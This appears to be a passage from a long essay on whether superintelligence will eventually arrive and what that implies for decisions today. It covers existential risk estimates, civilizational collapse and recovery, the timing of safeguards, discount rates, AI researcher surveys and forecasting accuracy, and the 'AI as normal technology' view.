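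According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made risks, 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If these risks are independent, they add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% in the example above. More than half of that total comes from the unforeseen and mixed groups, for which there is the least evidence. A dystopia might also keep AI research going.

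Ord writes that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even this range surprisingly precise and thinks the estimates may be off by orders of magnitude. If the risk without AI were a third as high, civilization's chance of surviving 5,000 years would rise from 1% to 22%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was avoiding the worst emissions path and extreme warming looked less likely for a given amount of carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new estimates, because the old ones were heavily rounded and none had moved far.

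### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to improve on individual guesses. According to Hadshar, who summarized the results with the institute, the tournament involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning and revised their estimates. Nobody could check predictions about 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's answers.

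The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction, while superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.09% for extinction and 5.9% for catastrophe, though these sums are approximate because medians needn't add up exactly. Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

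The table turns these estimates into a constant yearly risk and shows the chance of avoiding each kind of disaster. It leaves out risks from AI.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, probable upper limit (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 0.0011% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |
| Extinction from all causes except AI (superforecasters) | 0.0012% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |
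| Extinction through nuclear war alone (experts) | 0.007% | 99.6% | 97% | 70% |
| Death of more than 10% of people (superforecasters) | 0.08% | 96% | 68% | 2% |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | 0.09% | 96% | 63% | 1% |

Interruption is unlikely on every estimate if superintelligence is 50 years away, but if it is 5,000 years away, the chance of getting there ranges from 1% to 94% depending on the estimate. The estimates differ partly because forecasters were estimating different things, and none of them estimated the chance that AI progress stops for good. Some estimated the chance of extinction, which leaves out a permanent collapse that would also stop progress. Others estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, which includes catastrophes whose survivors could carry on with AI research.

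The estimates also differ on causes. Ord considers an engineered pandemic about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear war.

It's hard to tell whose forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most accurate participants did not share a particular view of long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI. Experts had given an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters a 2.3% chance, that it would achieve gold-level performance at the International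 Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

Debate didn't settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, and suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how one asks for them. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. The format probably affects experts less, but nobody has shown how much less.

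### Bostrom's four futures

Most disasters would leave survivors. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Whether a smaller disaster ends AI progress depends on what the survivors do.

Bostrom divides humanity's possible futures into four families:

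- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and leaves no successors.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilization repeatedly falls and recovers without ever getting much further than before.
- **Plateau:** technology levels off before it fundamentally changes human life.
- **Posthumanity:** technology does change human life fundamentally, which superintelligent machines could bring about.

He thinks endless cycles of collapse are unlikely because their cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that know about it and try to prevent it, without ever killing everyone. The usual explanations of past collapses don't fit this requirement well. Joseph Tainter blames the rising cost of running complex societies, and Jared Diamond often points to environmental damage, but some later civilization could learn to avoid either problem.

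The cycles are also less likely to persist over longer periods. If each has a 10% chance of being the last, there is a 90% chance that the pattern ends within 22 cycles. The "any nonzero rate" argument uses the same reasoning, but Bostrom notes that the cycles could continue forever if the chance of an ending shrank towards zero fast enough. The pattern could also end in extinction instead of a breakthrough.

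A plateau could last longer if a very stable political system with extensive surveillance kept technology where it is. But Bostrom thinks this too becomes less likely over longer periods, since any decision to stop would have to hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years. The cumulative chances of extinction and of reaching posthumanity, by contrast, can only rise with time. Posthumanity, unlike extinction, might not be permanent, because a posthuman civilization could fall back to the human condition.

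### Recovery after a collapse

Chalmers gives nuclear war as an example of a defeater because it might set technology back enormously. A thousand-year setback would upset his timetable, which is measured in centuries, but it would refute the claim that superintelligence arrives eventually only if the survivors could never rebuild.

Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but civilization could never recover from. There is no direct evidence on recovery from a global collapse, because every past collapse was local and other societies carried on. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and Gutenberg was printing books there about a hundred years later. But most of Europe's towns, tools and institutions survived the plague, whereas a nuclear war might destroy them.

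Farming began independently in several places, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, so survivors who lost it could probably develop it again. Industrialization began in Britain and spread before any other society could industrialize independently, so we can't tell how likely it was.

Population loss alone would not prevent recovery. If a disaster killed 99% of people, 80 million would remain, far more than the roughly 5 million alive when farming began. Growing by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that even a very severe collapse would be unlikely to lead to extinction within decades, partly because stored food and surviving tools would give people time to relearn how to support themselves.

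A more serious worry is that the first industrial civilization has used up the resources that made industry possible. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that once a civilization had exhausted its coal, oil and rich metal ores, no successor could redevelop advanced technology. The British coal industry began with seams close to the surface, and people have since mined many of the deposits that are easiest to reach.

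Hoyle was probably too pessimistic about metals, because the ruins of cities would contain huge quantities of refined steel and copper. About a trillion tonnes of recoverable coal also remain, enough for more than 15,000 years at the rate Britain mined it in 1850. Much of it lies too deep to mine without powered pumps, but some, as in Wyoming, is near enough to the surface for open-cast mining.

In a 2015 essay in Aeon magazine, the scientist Lewis Dartnell considered whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels. Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal, and during the Second World War about a million vehicles ran on gas from wood. Water and wind can generate electricity. He thought it might be possible, but slower and harder, because people would need to grow fuel on land that could produce food. A shortage of fossil fuels therefore looks more likely to delay recovery than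 to prevent it, though nobody has tested this.

A delay allows more time for something else to go wrong, but it probably doesn't add much risk. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year on natural extinction risk implies at most an 11% chance of extinction in that time. The limit suits this case well because it is based mostly on the survival of small groups with simple tools. Those groups also had no nuclear weapons, and the survivors of a collapse might lose theirs.

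The man-made dangers would return with industry. If every industrial civilization has an even chance of collapsing before it builds superintelligence, and one collapse in ten is permanent, the probability that some civilization eventually succeeds is 91%. If half the collapses are permanent, the probability is 67%. But the odds might get worse with each attempt, because every civilization that runs on coal leaves less of it for the next.

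## Does "eventually" matter for decisions today?

Someone can accept that machines will eventually become superintelligent and still see no reason to act now. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, took roughly this view in Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that people hadn't even landed on the planet yet.

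Ng thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he said he didn't know how to work productively on a problem that distant. He worried that it distracted people from a more immediate problem, the loss of jobs to automation. He complained in a 2017 talk that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Harris quotes the Mars remark without naming Ng. He says the most common reason people give for not worrying is that superintelligence is a long way off. He calls bringing up the time horizon "a total non sequitur" because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If that takes 60 years and superintelligence is 50 years away, the work should have started ten years ago.

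This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that 50 years is obviously plenty of time. But the time horizon still matters, because Harris is comparing the time until superintelligence with the time needed to make it safe. He also doesn't answer Ng's claim that useful work wasn't yet possible. That claim was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when researchers can test safeguards on systems that prove conjectures mathematicians couldn't prove.

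Harris also borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in 50 years and people should get ready. Harris thinks everyone would feel more urgency about the aliens than they do about AI. Russell also objected to Ng's comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that companies and governments are putting enormous resources into more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars.

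Russell is right about that difference, but the aliens' message includes a date, and the "any progress" argument doesn't. If the aliens had said only that they would come some day, people would still want to know who they were and how fast they could travel, but nobody would know whether to build defences this decade or in the year 5000.

### What a decision needs

Suppose a safeguard takes 15 years to develop, and a government can start work on it now or in 10 years. The safeguard will be ready in year 15 if the government starts now and in year 25 if it waits. Waiting therefore does harm only if superintelligence arrives between those years. If it arrives earlier, neither choice produces the safeguard in time, and if it arrives later, both do.

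How likely that is depends on the hazard rate, applied here to the arrival of superintelligence.

| Chance of arrival each year | Before year 15 | Between years 15 and 25 | After year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 13.4% | 7% |
| 5% | 54% | 18.6% | 28% |
| 2% | 26% | 13.5% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.1% | 99.75% |

Given unlimited time, superintelligence is certain to arrive at every rate in the table, but the chance that waiting does harm is about 190 times as high at 5% a year as at 0.01%. Someone who knows only that superintelligence will arrive eventually can't tell which rate applies.

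The table also shows that faster progress doesn't always strengthen the case for starting this safeguard. At 10% a year, superintelligence will probably arrive before the safeguard is ready, even if work starts today. People who expect that rate should look for a safeguard that takes three years instead of 15.

Starting early is worthwhile if the extra cost is smaller than the expected loss from waiting. At 2% a year, the loss the safeguard would prevent has to be at least 7.4 times the extra cost. At 0.1%, it has to be about 100 times the cost, and at 0.01% about 1,000 times.

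### What gives a distant event weight

A distant event can require action now if preparing for it takes long enough. If superintelligence were at least 50 years away, people could wait 35 years to start on a safeguard that takes 15 years to develop, but only five years to start on one that takes 45. Harris says nobody knows how long AI safety will take, and the possibility that it will take a long time is a reason to start soon. This reasoning still depends on a rough estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. If it were 5,000 years away, even a safeguard that took 200 years to develop could wait.

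Irreversible choices also matter. A company that publishes the full workings of an AI model can't take them back, because other people will have copied them. Harris believes people may get only one chance to set the initial conditions of a superintelligent system that can change itself. But that chance comes when somebody builds the system, so anyone making a decision today has to ask which of today's choices will still constrain people then.

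The prospect of eventual superhuman AI probably does matter for some decisions today. Countries agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to claim the Moon as territory, two years before anyone stood there. Agreement was probably easier before any country had a base to defend. An early treaty on AI might have the same advantage, but negotiators would have to write rules for machines they couldn't yet describe.

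Very large stakes can outweigh a low probability. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in the ten years when waiting does harm. Suppose it then has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the safeguard would prevent one in ten such disasters. Starting now would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster. With eight billion people alive, that would save roughly 780,000 lives on average, which would justify a very expensive safeguard.

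However, the result is only as reliable as the three probabilities behind it, and for a distant technology all three are close to guesses. Similar calculations support work on engineered pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. The large stakes make AI worth attention, but ranking it against these other dangers requires knowing how likely each is to happen soon.

### Discounting the future

Many economists discount future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for 23% of the same harm today, and a harm 500 years away counts for about one part in 2.6 million. If the discount applies to people's welfare, the death of eight billion people in 500 years matters as much as about 3,000 deaths now.

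Discounting money is much less controversial than discounting welfare. If investments earn 3% a year after inflation, someone who needs $1 billion in 50 years can set aside $228 million today. People in the future may also be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. Economists usually combine these ideas in a formula named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate for money = δ + η × g

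Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The moral dispute is mostly about δ, the discount on welfare itself.

Ramsey thought δ should be zero. In 1928 he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. If welfare were discounted at 3% a year, people in 1526 would have been right to prevent one death among themselves even if doing so caused more than two million deaths in 2026, a conclusion few people alive today would accept.

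Defenders of a positive δ reply that people prefer to have good things sooner, and that a democratic government should respect that preference. They also point out that with no discount, the present generation might have to give up most of what it has for the sake of endless future generations. This is a serious difficulty, but a limit on how much one generation owes to others would address it more directly, without making a death matter less because it happens later.

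The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus had this dispute over climate change. Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity might no longer exist. Nordhaus used 1.5%. They also disagreed about growth and η, so Stern's full rate came to about 1.4% and Nordhaus's to about 5.5%. Damage of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $500,000 today at Stern's rate and $69,000 at Nordhaus's. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting for a 2018 paper, and the median answer for δ was 0.5%, while the most common was zero.

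Uncertainty about the right discount rate increases the weight given to the distant future, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average weight on effects 500 years away comes almost entirely from the 1% case, and is the same as at a constant rate of about 1.1%. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a rate that starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

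Discounting has little effect on whether to start the 15-year safeguard now or wait. A disaster in 20 years keeps 55% of its weight at a discount rate of 3% a year, while raising the hazard rate from 0.1% to 2% changes the result almost fourteenfold. The discount rate matters more when estimating how bad human extinction would be. If population and welfare stayed constant forever, the whole future would be worth about 34 years of present welfare at a 3% discount rate, and about 1,000 years at 0.1%. Someone who cares mainly about distant generations can therefore consider extinction about 30 times as bad, but still needs to know how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon.

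### Reasons to wait

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord argued that people are nearsighted about the future, so work done long in advance is often badly aimed. For example, a researcher who took Good's 1965 warning about AI seriously might have spent the next twenty years making logic-based programs safe, but today's leading systems are neural networks.

Later researchers know more and have better tools. Somebody who invests money at 3% a year for 50 years can then hire more than four times as many of them as they could today, if wages don't rise in the meantime. Money can't always make up for lost time, though, because adding people doesn't speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as a safety test that follows an AI system for ten years.

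Ord lists some kinds of work that are better done early. Changing the direction of a field is easier before people have committed to a particular approach. Learning is useful for longer if it comes first. A research community also needs time to grow. If every researcher trains one new colleague every five years, one researcher today becomes eight in 15 years. None of this work requires knowing exactly what future machines will look like.

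In 2015, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that, other things being equal, people today do the most good by preparing for superintelligence to arrive early. Only people working in the next few years can prepare for an arrival in 2035, while several later generations can help prepare for one in 2150 and will probably put more people on the problem. The "any progress" argument is of little use in preparing for early arrival, because it concerns what happens if progress is slow.

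Another reason to give less weight to distant outcomes is that the effects of present actions may not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled this by supposing that later events may cancel the effects of what people do now. A war, a new government or a new way of building AI could make present rules useless. A safeguard with a 1% chance of being undone each year has a 61% chance of surviving 50 years but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. This risk reduces the value of early work much as a discount rate would, but without assuming that future people matter less.

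### Easier to predict, but not easier to use

Bostrom argues that the far future is not always harder to predict than the near future, so distance in time alone is not a reason to dismiss "eventually". We may be unable to predict where a traveller will be one hour after setting out, yet able to predict that she will have reached her destination after five. Someone can likewise use the "any progress" argument to predict where AI will end up without predicting how it will get there.

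His example works because people know roughly how long the journey takes. With AI, they may be confident that superhuman systems will eventually arrive without knowing whether that will take ten years or ten thousand. Such a prediction can be correct without helping anyone decide what to do this year.

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, have argued that people can prepare for the future without predicting it accurately. In their view, preparation needs knowledge, close attention to the present, a capacity to learn from experience, and institutions that can adapt. Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. For example, experience is useless unless past lessons will apply to future situations, and people have to predict which institutions will be resilient. But he agrees that flexible plans that work in a wide range of cases are often a good idea.

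According to Fisher and Severini, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years because he was sceptical of longer forecasts. Ten years is a reasonable horizon for estimating productivity, but it is too short for planning a safeguard that takes 15 years to build.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of experts are the most common way to put dates on "eventually". AI Impacts runs the largest regular one and has now done so four times. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After it removed the people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

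Some survey respondents estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others answer a similar question about every occupation. The table gives the combined answers from each round.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Years ahead | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
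| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. But in the survey's latest round, it is 56 years later. Slow adoption by employers can't explain this, since both questions are about what machines could do, not what businesses would use. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute.

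Whether researchers are asked about tasks or occupations affects decisions. If the hazard rate is constant, an even chance of arrival within 18 years, the answer for tasks, implies an 18% chance of arrival between years 15 and 25. An even chance within 74 years, the answer for occupations, implies an 8% chance. Researchers asked about tasks therefore seem more than twice as worried about delay as those asked about occupations, although both come from the same group.

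Turning individual answers into a single date also requires judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. For example, some accounts give the date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and others as 2060.

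People who expect advanced AI soon may be more willing to answer such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 round for such bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the latest round think it probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

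An older survey was more vulnerable to this criticism. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. Respondents could also answer "never", and about 4% did so when asked for the year with a 50% chance and about 17% when asked for the year with a 90% chance.

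AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 70% thought the argument identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many respondents therefore seem to have seen no contradiction between taking the problem seriously and leaving it for later.

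### Forecasting panels in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

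The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' estimate of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, their figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065. They also imply a roughly 18% chance that AGI arrives between 15 and 25 years from now. Superintelligence could come much later than AGI.

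The question is also about what the panel will say, which may differ from what will be true. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that an earlier report had presented one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say the state of AI in 2030 looked most like the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

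Expert forecasts vary widely around the median. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

A smaller survey found a similar range of views about superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% of them thought AGI already existed, and only 3.9% (four people) thought it impossible. For superintelligence, 5.9% thought it already existed, while 12.7% thought it was more than 25 years away. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

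### How wrong the forecasts have been

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals. AI did the first within about three years.

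AI has also reached or nearly reached some near-term forecasts much earlier than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3 hours and 24 minutes 80% of the time. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before that survey ended.

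*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

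These errors concern tests and well-defined problems, where AI has improved fastest, so they are weaker evidence about when AI will become superintelligent. Earlier forecasters also made the opposite mistake. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 18 years in AI Impacts' latest round and the 24 years in the median expert's conditional forecast both fall in this range.

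Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date in the AI Impacts surveys for AI to do every task moved 19 years closer, from 2061 to 2042, which doesn't fit the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. But waiting until the danger is closer works only if people notice the change in time, and the date can move quickly. It became about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Someone planning a safeguard with a 15-year lead time could have used the 2022 date to schedule a start in 2045, then a year later would have had to bring the start forward to 2032.

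### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute whether it is useful to plan for superintelligence at all. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will depend on ordinary institutions.

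Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations learn to use those products. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century but gained little until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around the motors, which took about forty years. They expect similar delays for AI, particularly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

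Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, mostly because of their tools and institutions, since their brains have hardly changed. If people keep using AI as a tool, their own abilities will grow as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI won't forecast world events meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams that use simple automated tools.

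Their view challenges how people use the "any progress" argument but doesn't refute it, because the view is compatible with endless improvement in AI. If powerful AI spreads slowly, people can use the years between a new capability and its widespread use to prepare safeguards. A hospital regulator, for instance, can wait to see what a diagnostic system does before writing the rules.

This argument works for dangers that come from widespread use, but much less well for a disaster that an AI system could cause inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this exception more important, because a company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. However, the best models still fail many ordinary office tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

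In the 2026 survey, experts on the forecasting panel gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave the same chance that its impact would be greater, comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning better defences and institutions that limit the damage from failures of any kind. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting AI to a few companies, could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Stronger computer security is useful on either view. A government that can't tell which view is right can begin with such measures, though they may not be enough against a system far more capable than the people who designed the defences.

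### What "eventually" can justify

If superintelligence is certain to arrive but could be any number of years away, it makes sense to measure AI progress, because measurement costs little and may give early warning. It also makes sense to keep a few people working on problems with very long lead times, and to avoid commitments that later generations couldn't undo. None of these steps requires knowing when superintelligence will arrive, and they take so few resources that even a small chance of early arrival would justify them.

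Expensive measures require evidence about timing. Harris calls for something like a Manhattan Project to prevent an arms race and align AI with human interests. The original began in 1942, less than four years after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know which element would sustain one, so a project of that size would have had nothing to build at the time. He took the sensible precaution of patenting the idea and having the British navy keep the patent secret from 1936.

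Slowing AI development would also delay new medicines and other benefits, so proposals to do it are reasonable only if dangerous systems may be fairly close. The forecasts from 2026 and the recent speed of progress give some support for that. The "any progress" argument gives none, because it applied equally well in 1863, when Butler made it and nobody could have done anything useful about it.
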